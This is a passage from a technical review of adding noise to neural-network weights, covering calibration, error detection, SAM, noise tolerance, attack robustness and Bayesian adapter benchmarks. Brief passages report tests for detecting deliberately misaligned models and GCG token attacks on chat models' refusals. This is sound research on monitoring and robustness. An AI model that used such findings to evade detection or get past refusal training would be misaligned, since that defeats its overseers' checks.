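| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned, Turkish to English | 15.3 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| 261 million weights, from scratch, English to German | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| About 100 million weights, from scratch, German to English | 34.5 | 34.6 | 36.0 |

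Noise around a single solution helped Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion weights, and did almost nothing for the small models. The models also differed in training. Gemma-2B was already pretrained and learned only a LoRA adapter with 0.9 million weights, while the small models learned all their weights from scratch. Daheim and colleagues attribute the different results to the training method, since a distribution over a small adapter may be easier to learn. The comparison can't separate the effect of training method from that of size, so it isn't clear evidence against the idea that gains shrink with size.

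Summaries of news articles were less factually consistent after training with IVON than after ordinary training, but the noise from drawing weights from IVON's posterior partly made up for this. The factual consistency score was 27.5 after ordinary training, 23.6 with IVON's average weights and 26.1 with four draws.

Across methods, quality rose with the diversity of the models' outputs. Daheim and colleagues increased diversity by widening the posterior, which sometimes improved the small models' translations too.

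They also used the similarity scores to decide when a model should decline to translate. With ordinary sampling, scores from one set of weights were already useful, and using several sets improved them. With beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial texts, the single-model scores failed completely because the candidates were too similar to indicate uncertainty. Combining whole translations from several models worked much better, and the gain was larger than with sampling.

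### Sensitive inputs are not always suspicious

All these methods assume that a model's output is more sensitive to noise when something is wrong. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested a related assumption and found the opposite. For each input, its researchers moved the weights in random directions and measured how far the weights could move before the output probabilities changed by a fixed amount. A large distance means a large "local volume" of weight settings that give similar outputs. Anomalous inputs, on which a model behaves differently than on trusted data, had large volumes, although the researchers had expected small ones.

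Averaged over eight datasets, this score had an AUROC of 0.380, so anomalous inputs were usually less sensitive than normal ones. Reversing the score would give 0.620, still well below the best activation-based method, which averaged 0.762 over ten datasets. A second score compared each input's pattern of distances, over a fixed set of directions, with the pattern on trusted data. It had an AUROC of 0.572.

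The result doesn't refute the error-detection experiments, because an anomalous input is different from a wrong answer. But if a model has firmly learned an unusual behaviour, that behaviour may be very stable under noise. The same could be true of a false claim that appeared often in the training data, in which case weight noise would fail to reveal the model's confident errors.

EleutherAI also tried to distinguish deliberately misaligned models from normal ones. Random noise in the activations separated them well, but noise in the weights did not, even when the researchers restricted both kinds of noise to the same layer. The comparison is imperfect because the activation noise was much stronger, but the result is a reason to doubt that success with activation noise, such as that of Liu and colleagues, will carry over to independent noise in the weights.

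### Whether noise adds information beyond sampling

The temperature comparison by Liu and colleagues is the best evidence that noise helps find wrong answers. Ten answers from perturbed copies of the model identified errors better than ten ordinary samples at any temperature tested, with no noticeable extra running time. However, the comparison covers only one dataset and a 2023 model that solved about 24% of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the TokUR experiments, solved 92% of a similar set, which leaves far fewer errors to find. The TokUR results support a small benefit from using epistemic uncertainty to choose among answers, but no benefit from using total uncertainty.

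A better test would use a fixed set of answers already marked right or wrong. Researchers would first predict correctness from log-probability, length and agreement among ordinary samples, then add the disagreement between perturbed copies of the model and see whether the predictions improve on new questions. Until someone runs such a test, noise is a plausible supplement to repeated sampling. Its measured benefit is a few hundredths of AUROC on models of up to 13 billion weights.

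## Robustness experiments: shifted data, hostile inputs and damaged weights

The calibration and error-detection experiments mostly tested intact models on questions from familiar datasets. Researchers also hope that weight perturbation will make models more robust to shifted data, hostile inputs and damaged weights. In most of this work, they either perturb the weights during training and then use a single ordinary model, or add noise to a finished model to see how much it tolerates, rather than averaging perturbed copies.

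### Training against the worst nearby weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which adapts the method to training on human preferences, gives the standard objective. In the notation used here, it is

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

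where ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the true maximum at every training step would take far too long, so SAM approximates it with the gradient. Each step has three parts.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to w + ρg/‖g‖, and compute the gradient there.
3. Go back to w and update it with this new gradient.

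Suppose a model has two weights and its gradient is (3, 4), with length 5. With ρ = 0.1, the temporary move is (0.06, 0.08). If the gradient at the new point is (3.2, 6), the loss curves much more steeply along the second weight, and SAM changes that weight more than ordinary training would. SAM takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training because every step needs two gradients.

Foret and colleagues proposed SAM in 2020, and it improved image classifiers. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) combined worst-case weight changes with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. The aim was to make robustness to attacks carry over from the training images to new ones.

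For language models, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyTune*, used a much simpler method, adding random noise to a pretrained model once, before fine-tuning. Their theory was that the model might have overfitted its pretraining tasks. The noise was uniform and proportional to the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix. They reported consistent improvements on GLUE, a set of English language tasks, and XTREME, a multilingual set. Like the early gains from SAM in language, these came from fine-tuning pretrained models.

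### Why flatter language models were not better

SAM did much worse when Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) used it to pretrain language models in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*. They trained transformers on C4, a collection of web text, with about 20 tokens per weight. The table gives the loss on held-out text for AdamW (the usual optimiser), SAM and the best of their repaired versions of SAM.

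| Weights (millions) | AdamW | SAM | Repaired SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 43 | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| 118 | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| 1,208 | 2.63 | Failed | 2.61 |

SAM performed worse than AdamW at every size despite using twice the computation per step, and at 1.2 billion weights its training broke down numerically. In a shorter set of runs, increasing ρ gradually at the start prevented the breakdown, but SAM then only matched AdamW. In further tests, SAM usually performed best with the smallest ρ tried, which suggests that the ideal value was zero.

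Singh and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing two ways that training can reduce the curvature of the loss. It can make the logits respond more smoothly to the weights, which is the intended effect, or it can move the logits to values where the loss curves less. For a question with two options, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit difference is p(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence. The curvature is 0.25 at a confidence of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. Training can therefore flatten the loss just by making the model more confident, even when its answers are wrong.

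In image classifiers, the two effects contributed about equally for most of training. In language models, the change in the logits accounted for nearly all of SAM's push towards lower curvature, and this change tended to work against the intended effect. The final models fit this explanation. At 24 million weights, SAM reduced the largest curvature from 10.6 to 2.7, compared with 6.2 for the repaired version, but the SAM model had the worst loss of the three. If SAM flattens the loss by raising confidence, it would also tend to make an overconfident model worse calibrated. Averaging perturbed copies, by contrast, usually lowers confidence.

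The repair, Functional-SAM, uses the chain rule to split the gradient of the loss into two factors, the derivative of the logits with respect to the weights and the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. SAM computes both factors at the perturbed weights, while Functional-SAM computes the first at the perturbed weights and the second at the original weights. The version in the table also scales the perturbation separately for each weight, using statistics that AdamW already keeps.

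The improvement over AdamW fell from 0.06 at 24 million weights to 0.02 at 1.2 billion. This is weak evidence that gains shrink with size, because Singh and colleagues tuned ρ less finely for the larger models, and the improvement fell only from 0.04 to 0.03 when they trained every size for the same 10,000 steps. They also gave both methods the same number of steps, although AdamW could have taken about twice as many with the same computation. It isn't clear that the repaired method would still do better if both used equal computation.

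The held-out text came from the same source as the training text, so these results measure ordinary generalisation, not robustness to shifted data. Chen and colleagues ran a small test that comes closer to measuring such robustness. They pretrained a model of GPT-2's design with 127 million weights, computing each gradient at randomly perturbed weights with σ = 0.01. On tasks unlike the training text, this model had higher accuracy than an AdamW-trained model on four and lower accuracy on two. Its largest gain, from 51.4% to 57.7%, was on a sentiment task where guessing gets about 50%. These results are little evidence of a general benefit on unfamiliar data. Benchmarks of Bayesian adapters test performance on such data more directly.

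### Measuring how much damage a model tolerates

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, measured how much weight noise five image classifiers tolerate. The paper is about removing the influence of unwanted training data, and they wanted to show that two models with similar weights can behave very differently. They added noise to all weights at eight scales (σ) between 0.0005 and 0.1. The table gives the smallest σ that reduced accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by at least ten percentage points.

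| Model | σ | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.001 | 81.2 | 31.7 |
| RepVGG-A2 | 0.002 | 77.0 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 81.5 | 41.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | 82.7 | 40.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.02 | 77.8 | 19.7 |

The scales differ by a factor of 20, and they don't follow model size. EfficientNet-B0, which tolerated the most noise, is the smallest of the five, with about 5 million weights. The steps between noise scales were coarse, so each drop is far larger than ten points, and all the tests used one random seed. Still, the differences suggest that a noise scale that suits one network may not suit another. ResNet-50 lost about 50 points at σ = 0.001, while the best scales for the ImageNet networks of Mehrtash and colleagues were 0.001 to 0.003, with noise in the convolutional layers only.

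Tolerance also depends on the kind of damage. In a separate test, Alkhatib and colleagues reversed the signs of randomly chosen first-layer weights, keeping the total change below 2% of the length of the whole weight vector. ConvNeXt-T lost 82 percentage points and ViT-B/16 lost 12, although both had reached the ten-point limit at the same scale of Gaussian noise.

Robustness to weight errors matters for analog chips, which store weights as physical quantities such as electrical conductance. These quantities are never exact, and independent normal noise is a convenient model of the errors. Real faults may instead affect neighbouring weights together, grow over time or leave a weight stuck at one value. A software test with normal noise can identify fragile networks, but it can't show how a network will perform on a particular chip.

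### Basins in larger language models

Chen and colleagues define the size of a language model's basin by how much noise in its weights the model tolerates. A model has a "σ-basin" on a benchmark if copies with noise of scale σ score, on average, within a small tolerance of the original's score. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the general-knowledge and mathematics scores stayed constant up to a scale of about 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

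These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim, quoted in the mathematical analysis, that over 90% of random directions leave the score for harmful requests unchanged at σ = 0.01. In the detailed results, that score stays constant only up to about σ = 0.001. Chen and colleagues also give two different scales, 0.003 and 0.03, for the same calculation. The exact scales are uncertain, but comparisons between models within one experiment are less affected.

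Among six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the smallest had no clear flat basin, so its scores began to change as soon as noise was added. The largest had the widest basin on every benchmark, nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. This happened even though, according to the width calculation in the mathematical analysis, the same σ disturbs each layer of a wider model more.

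Model size may not be the whole reason. Chen and colleagues found that easier benchmarks tend to have wider basins. Any given benchmark is easier for a larger model, so the model's correct answers may lead the alternatives by a wider margin, and noise would have to move the logits further to change them. An experimenter could separate this effect from size itself by comparing models on questions they answer with similar confidence.

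A wide basin helps if the weights are damaged, but it doesn't imply that a model handles difficult questions better. It may also make a perturbation ensemble less useful, because the copies will disagree less often.

### Longer training can make weights more fragile

Training length also affects tolerance of weight noise. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added noise in proportion to the spread that each weight had before training. For the same amount of noise, perplexity (the exponential of the NLL, for which lower is better) rose more the longer a model had trained.

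Longer training improves the undamaged model but also makes it more sensitive to noise. Suppose three versions, each trained longer than the last, have perplexities of 30, 28 and 27.5, and noise adds 1, 2 and 4. The damaged versions then have perplexities of 31, 30 and 31.5, so the middle one is best. Springer and colleagues found this U-shaped curve, and with more noise its lowest point came earlier in training.

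Fine-tuning had a similar effect. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, performed 2% to 3% worse on several benchmarks if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. A version with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. The decline could still appear in the larger model after more pretraining, because 3 trillion tokens is about 430 tokens per weight for that model, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller one.

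Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend in their 127-million-weight model, whose basin widened during pretraining. Their main runs used roughly 160 tokens per weight, about eight times the standard allowance of 20. In the experiments they describe in most detail, Springer and colleagues trained models with 30 million weights on between about 130 and 4,300 tokens per weight. Tolerance may first grow and then decline, but the teams also measured it differently. Springer and colleagues recorded the rise in perplexity and finished every run with a learning rate of zero, while Chen and colleagues followed the shape of the loss through a single run.

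Training length could also distort the comparison of basin sizes. If a developer trains every model in a family on the same number of tokens, a model with 0.5 billion weights is trained on 64 times as many tokens per weight as one with 32 billion. The smallest model might then be the most fragile because of those extra tokens per weight rather than its size. Separating the two explanations requires models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens per weight.

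The choice of optimiser also matters. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of each update across the directions of a weight matrix. They pretrained models with 30 to 600 million weights, fine-tuned them and measured what they learned and what they forgot. Muon always gave a lower pretraining loss, but after enough pretraining, the AdamW models had the better combination of learning and forgetting.

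For fine-tuning on mathematics, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight in the smallest models and at only 10 in the largest. At a fixed number of tokens per weight, the models trained with Muon also forgot more than the AdamW models, and the gap widened with size. A comparison of noise tolerance across sizes should therefore use the same optimiser throughout. Otherwise, a difference that comes from training may be mistaken for an effect of size.

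To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues use a ratio that measures how secure an answer is. It is the correct logit minus the average incorrect logit, divided by the standard deviation of the incorrect logits. If the noise on each logit is as large as this standard deviation, their formula guarantees that, on average, at least 84% of the incorrect options stay below the correct one when the ratio is 4, and at least 75% when it is 3. The ratio was higher for Muon after short training and for AdamW after long training, matching the fine-tuning results. But it describes noise in the logits, so it doesn't directly measure tolerance of noise in the weights.

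### What a basin guarantees about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights too, and Chen and colleagues use the basin to limit how much ability a model can lose. Let p be the average score of noisy copies of the original model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let d be the distance by which fine-tuning moves the weights. Then

average score of noisy copies after fine-tuning ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve Φ. The idea is that the noisy copies form a cloud around the weights. If fine-tuning moves the centre of the cloud by much less than σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap and contain nearly the same models, so their average scores can't differ much.

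With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.83 if d is 0.001, 0.61 if d is 0.003 and only 0.02 if d is 0.01. Fine-tuning moves the weights much further. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate. Training on harmful requests moved them by as little as 0.07. The formula guarantees practically nothing at these distances, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It also applies only to the noisy copies, not to the single model that people would normally use.

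The guarantee is weak because it has to cover the most damaging direction. Random noise with σ = 0.003 moves 7 billion weights by a total distance of about 251, since the many tiny changes add up. Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning is safe because it usually stays within this distance, but the direction of the change matters more than the distance. When they moved the weights in the direction of fine-tuning on harmful requests, the model quickly lost its tendency to refuse them, while its general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

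Noise during pretraining can widen the basin. The table gives the loss of three versions of the 127-million-weight model, each trained for 40,000 steps, with different amounts of noise added after training. The SAM results are for ρ = 1.0, which tolerated more noise than ρ = 0.1.

| Training | No noise | σ = 0.010 | σ = 0.020 | σ = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 7.41 |
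| SAM | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 5.01 |
| Random weight noise | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.52 |

Training with random noise made the undamaged model slightly worse and the heavily damaged model much better. It also needed only one gradient per step, while SAM needed two.

The noise-trained model also forgot less in fine-tuning. In a longer run of 300,000 steps, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its loss on the original training text from 2.97 to 3.37, while the AdamW model's loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49. Both models learned the new task at nearly the same rate. On web text, mathematics and code, SAM forgot less than the noise-trained model when fine-tuning moved the weights only a little, but more when it moved them a lot.

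### Weight noise and hostile inputs

Chen and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that tolerating small weight changes helps a model withstand hostile inputs. A language model first multiplies each token's code by an embedding matrix W and passes the resulting list of numbers to the next layer. A suitable change in W would alter this list in the same way as replacing the token. A model that tolerates every small change in W must therefore tolerate the matching changes in its input.

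Chen and colleagues put the distance between the old and new lists of numbers into the same formula, in place of d. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score stays above one half only if the distance is below about 0.004. Some pairs of tokens are very close, such as "hi" with and without a space in front, but few replacements produce such a small distance. They call the analysis heuristic. It considers only the first layer, and it doesn't extend to attacks that greatly change the number of tokens.

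Walter and colleagues (2025), as discussed by Chen and colleagues, found that hostile inputs can lie in flat regions where a model is confident. Perturbed copies of the model would then tend to repeat a wrong answer, as they might repeat a firmly learned false claim.

A direct test would compare how often attacks succeed against a single model and against a perturbation ensemble when the attacker knows about the noise. An attack designed for one set of weights might fail against the ensemble but succeed once the attacker optimises it against several noisy copies. The theoretical argument alone doesn't establish that weight noise protects language models from attack.

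### Does size protect against attacks?

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models should be harder to attack, reasoning that they have wider basins and that wide basins protect against attacks. Experiments only partly support this conclusion. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) describes early results from FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. Its researchers fine-tuned Pythia models, an open family in many sizes, for tasks such as detecting spam, then added ten tokens to each text to try to make the model misclassify it. The stronger of their two attacks, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to decide which token to change next.

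Larger models were somewhat harder to attack, but the trend was weak. Differences between training runs, or between nearby checkpoints of one run, could outweigh a doubling in size and sometimes a tenfold increase.

The full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It covered Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and added Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. To avoid confusing robustness with ability, it counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of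 two words, larger models were no harder to attack.

The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed for classification. But in a test of whether chat models refuse harmful requests, attacks succeeded less often against larger models. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Chen and colleagues also used chat versions of Qwen2.5, so the larger models may have both wider basins and greater resistance to attack without one causing the other.

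Training on attacked examples helped much more consistently. In the 2024 experiments on film reviews, FAR.AI trained models against a 10-step version of GCG and tested them with a 30-step version. After ten rounds of training, the attack succeeded about half the time against small models and less than 20% of the time against larger ones. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total because each example takes more computation to process.

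Howe and colleagues defended models by training them on attacked inputs, without weight noise. At every model size they studied, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that it could eventually reverse, but this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

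## Benchmark comparisons with cheaper methods, and the cost of each

Temperature scaling needs one trained model, one fitted number and one run per question, so a perturbation ensemble has to do clearly better to justify its extra computation. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two approaches, along with dropout and ensembles of LoRA adapters, on the same models and questions.

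### How the benchmark works

The team at the research institute SRI International fine-tuned Qwen3 text models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. It also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights, which accept images as well as text. The team trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on each model for 5,000 steps, with four questions per step. The results are averages over four random seeds.

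Ordinary LoRA runs the model once per question, with or without temperature scaling. The sampling methods average ten predictions, which come from ten separately trained adapters, from dropout left on after training, or from noisy adapters made with BLoB, ScalaBL or Training-Free Bayesianization. The benchmark also includes Laplace-LoRA.

Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original software instead of tuning them for each dataset, so Training-Free Bayesianization used its default tolerance, which is too strict for overfitted adapters. They applied temperature scaling only to the ordinary adapter, so the results don't show how well BLoB or a LoRA ensemble would do with it. Four of the five authors also developed ScalaBL.

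### The headroom argument

Most earlier tests of Bayesian adapters used datasets on which fine-tuning hardly improves a recent model. Samplawski and colleagues say these datasets lack headroom. The table shows accuracy and NLL for the 8-billion-weight models before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 91.2 → 91.8 | 0.95 → 0.83 |
| WinoGrande, small | 51.1 → 76.0 | 1.66 → 2.61 |
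| Circuit Logic (true-or-false outputs of logic circuits) | 38.7 → 84.2 | 2.01 → 0.29 |
| SLAKE (yes/no questions about medical scans) | 78.9 → 89.2 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA (matching a curve to its equation) | 67.3 → 96.6 | 1.92 → 0.09 |
| MathVerse (mathematics problems with diagrams) | 50.2 → 51.3 | 1.75 → 4.76 |

The gain on ARC-Challenge may be even smaller, because the detailed results give 91.2% after fine-tuning as well. If a model learns almost nothing new from fine-tuning, a Bayesian adapter uses a lot of compute mostly to adjust the model's confidence.

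Circuit Logic leaves less room for improvement than the pretrained model's 38.7% accuracy suggests, because that score is worse than guessing on a two-option task. In a separate test on the same kind of circuit, several 4-billion-weight adapters scored 61.3% with every seed. The two figures add up to 100%, so the pretrained model probably gave one answer almost every time, and those adapters the other. If so, always choosing the more common answer would score 61.3%, and fine-tuning improved on that by about 23 points, compared with 45 points over the pretrained model.

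Headroom alone also doesn't make noise useful, and the benefit of Bayesian adapters seems to depend more on having a small training set. Circuit Logic and SymbolicRegressionQA each have 10,000 training examples, and ordinary adapters on the 8-billion-weight model were already well calibrated on them, with ECEs of 2.7% and 1.6%. BLoB raised the NLL from 0.294 to 0.311 on Circuit Logic and from 0.092 to 0.102 on SymbolicRegressionQA. MathVerse has only 1,465 training examples, and ordinary fine-tuning made the model extremely overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the NLL from 4.76 to 1.14, while ScalaBL reduced it to 1.07 and also raised accuracy to 58.4%, the best result of any method.

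### Temperature scaling at each model size

The next table gives the NLL, averaged over ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA.

| Weights (billions) | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | BLoB | Training-Free Bayesianization | Ten adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| 1.7 | 1.15 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
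| 14 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Temperature scaling had a lower NLL than Training-Free Bayesianization on every dataset at every model size. BLoB did slightly better than temperature scaling up to 8 billion weights and slightly worse at 14 billion. Neither of these two methods had the lower average ECE at every size. From the smallest model to the largest, the average ECE was 6.1%, 4.4%, 2.8%, 2.5% and 2.0% with temperature scaling, and 4.3%, 4.7%, 2.5%, 2.4% and 2.3% with BLoB.

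BLoB's advantage was largest at 0.6 billion weights, where part of it came from higher accuracy (72.0% against 70.1%). Training with noise may have found better weights, as in the earlier experiments.

The claim that gains shrink with model size fits these figures only if we measure gains in absolute terms. BLoB lowered the NLL of ordinary LoRA by 1.49 in the smallest model and 0.16 in the largest, but the largest model's NLL was much lower to begin with. As a share of the original NLL, the reduction was 68% at 0.6 billion weights, about 60% at the three middle sizes and 49% at 14 billion. On SLAKE, BLoB's NLL was about 0.02 lower than that of temperature scaling with 2 and 4 billion weights, but slightly higher with 8 billion, the largest size tested. BLoB might need different settings in larger models, and the benchmark did not tune them.

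Dropout hardly helped at any size. Ensembles of ten adapters did better than one adapter but worse than a single temperature on average. But the ensembles may not have been trained in the same way as the single adapter. On SymbolicRegressionQA, the 2-billion-weight ensemble scored 92.5% and the single adapter 94.9%, and averaging predictions rarely lowers accuracy that much.

Laplace-LoRA's calibration got much worse as model size increased. On ARC-Challenge, its ECE rose from 5.7% in the smallest model to 45.7% in the largest, which answered 90% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of about 44%. Yang and colleagues had found much better results on Llama-2-7B, so the method seems to need checking on each new model.

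### What happens as the training set grows

WinoGrande has nested training sets of different sizes and one shared test set. The table gives the NLL of the 8-billion-weight model and the approximate number of passes over the training questions.

| Training questions | Passes | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | BLoB | Training-Free Bayesianization | Ten adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 2.06 | 2.54 |
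| 640 | 31 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With 10,234 questions, the methods were almost equal. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce. But every run trained on 20,000 examples in total, counting repeats, so questions in the smaller sets were repeated far more often. Stopping training earlier on the small sets might have prevented much of the overconfidence that the other methods then corrected.

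Temperature scaling was probably at a disadvantage on WinoGrande, because the validation questions used to fit the temperature came from the largest training set and may differ from the test questions. After scaling, the 0.6-billion-weight model had an NLL between 0.70 and 0.75 on all four sets, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. A high enough temperature brings any model's predictions close to 50%, so a temperature fitted well on questions like those in the test set would be very unlikely to give an NLL this high.

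It also had an advantage, because the validation set contained 30,164 labelled questions. A user with 160 training questions wouldn't have that many, and if they did, they would do better to train on them. Fitting one number requires far fewer labelled questions.

The smallest model's results also show why a low ECE can be misleading. With 160 training questions, BLoB had an ECE of 2.0%, compared with 40.7% for ordinary LoRA. But BLoB's accuracy was 50.2%, compared with LoRA's 55.5%, so its adapter was well calibrated only because it had learned nothing.

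### What one temperature cannot do

A single temperature gives the same confidence to two answers with identical logits, even if one is right and the other wrong. Weight noise can separate such answers, as it did for questions 1 and 2 in the mathematical analysis.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can assign different confidences to answers that started with the same confidence, but only if the remaining probability is spread differently across the other options. For example, if the probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 on one question and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 on another, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability to 0.52 on the first and 0.46 on the second.

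A fixed temperature also does not adjust when the data change. If a model is calibrated on familiar questions, the fitted temperature is near 1, so scaling barely changes the model's confidence on unfamiliar questions, where it makes more mistakes. Refitting the temperature requires new labelled examples, whereas averaging the predictions of perturbed copies might lower confidence without them.

### Tests on shifted data

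Samplawski and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics questions from MMLU. The table gives the average NLL over the five subjects.

| Weights (billions) | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | BLoB | Training-Free Bayesianization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.72 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 1.7 | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
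| 4 | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

On the new questions, the fixed temperature did better than BLoB from 1.7 billion weights upwards, by a margin that grew with model size. It lowered confidence on every question, which was closer to the correction needed, though neither method adjusted confidence enough. At 14 billion weights, ECE rose from 3.1% on OpenBookQA to an average of 10.9% on MMLU with temperature scaling, and from 2.5% to 17.1% with BLoB.

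Circuit Logic gave a different result. Each problem has two forms, a circuit diagram drawn with text characters and an equivalent logical formula, so an adapter can be trained on one form and tested on the other. For the 4-billion-weight model trained on formulas, fitting a temperature improved the NLL on formulas slightly, from 0.288 to 0.286, but worsened it on diagrams, from 0.773 to 0.848. The fitted temperature had apparently increased the model's confidence. On diagrams, BLoB had an NLL of 0.676 and Training-Free Bayesianization 0.650, both a little better than always predicting 50%.

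BLoB also gave more correct answers in some of these tests. After training on formulas, the 8-billion-weight model solved 74.0% of the diagrams with BLoB and 64.5% with ordinary LoRA. After training on diagrams, the 4-billion-weight model solved 80.3% of the formulas with BLoB and 66.0% without it, but the 1.7-billion-weight model solved 66.4% with BLoB and 78.4% without it. For some of these averages, scores differed widely between seeds. Training-Free Bayesianization, which adds noise to an ordinary adapter after training, lowered accuracy in seven of the eight tests. BLoB's better results therefore probably came from learning the weights under noise, not from averaging noisy predictions.

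A third test added visual noise to SLAKE's medical scans. At the highest noise level, the ordinary adapter was still confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA were much less confident in theirs. Temperature scaling was competitive with them. The measure covered only wrong answers, so any method that lowers confidence everywhere would do well on it. A better test of whether a method detects the noise is how far its confidence falls between clean and noisy scans.

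### Choosing which examples to label

The best results for Bayesian adapters came from active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples a person labels next. Samplawski and colleagues trained an adapter for 1,000 steps on ten labelled examples from SymbolicRegressionQA. They then scored 1,000 unlabelled examples, obtained labels for the ten most uncertain and trained a new adapter on the enlarged set, repeating this several times. The score was the mutual information I, the epistemic part of the uncertainty, for the sampling methods and entropy for single models.

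Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the single models. ScalaBL did best, followed by ten adapters and Training-Free Bayesianization, while BLoB was about as good as dropout. The methods ranked very differently in the earlier tests, so a method's success at calibration doesn't predict its success here.

The experiment doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty selected more useful examples, because the methods differed both in the examples they chose and in how they learned from them. Bayesian adapters tend to have a lower NLL after training on very few examples, however those were chosen. Training each method on randomly selected examples as well would separate the two effects. The result still matters in practice because temperature scaling needs labelled validation data, which are hard to spare when labels are scarce.

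### Noise in the features or logits

Adding noise near the end of a network avoids most of the repeated computation. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers, not language models, in *Consistency Calibration*. Their main method adds random noise to the logits 1,000 times, records which class scores highest each time, and uses a class's share of those results as its confidence. They also tried adding noise to the features (the numbers that enter the final layer), which requires repeating only that layer.

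On ImageNet, logit noise gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all six networks tested. For the image transformer ViT-B/16, the ECE was 5.6% without correction, 3.6% with temperature scaling and 1.7% with logit noise. Sixteen draws of noise were enough for good results.

Tao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the gap between the two highest logits. Among predictions with more than 99% confidence, the gap was usually smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so noise reversed the wrong ones more easily. In one example, a network gave a wrong answer with 0.997 confidence. Temperature scaling lowered the confidence only to 0.903, while logit noise lowered it much further.

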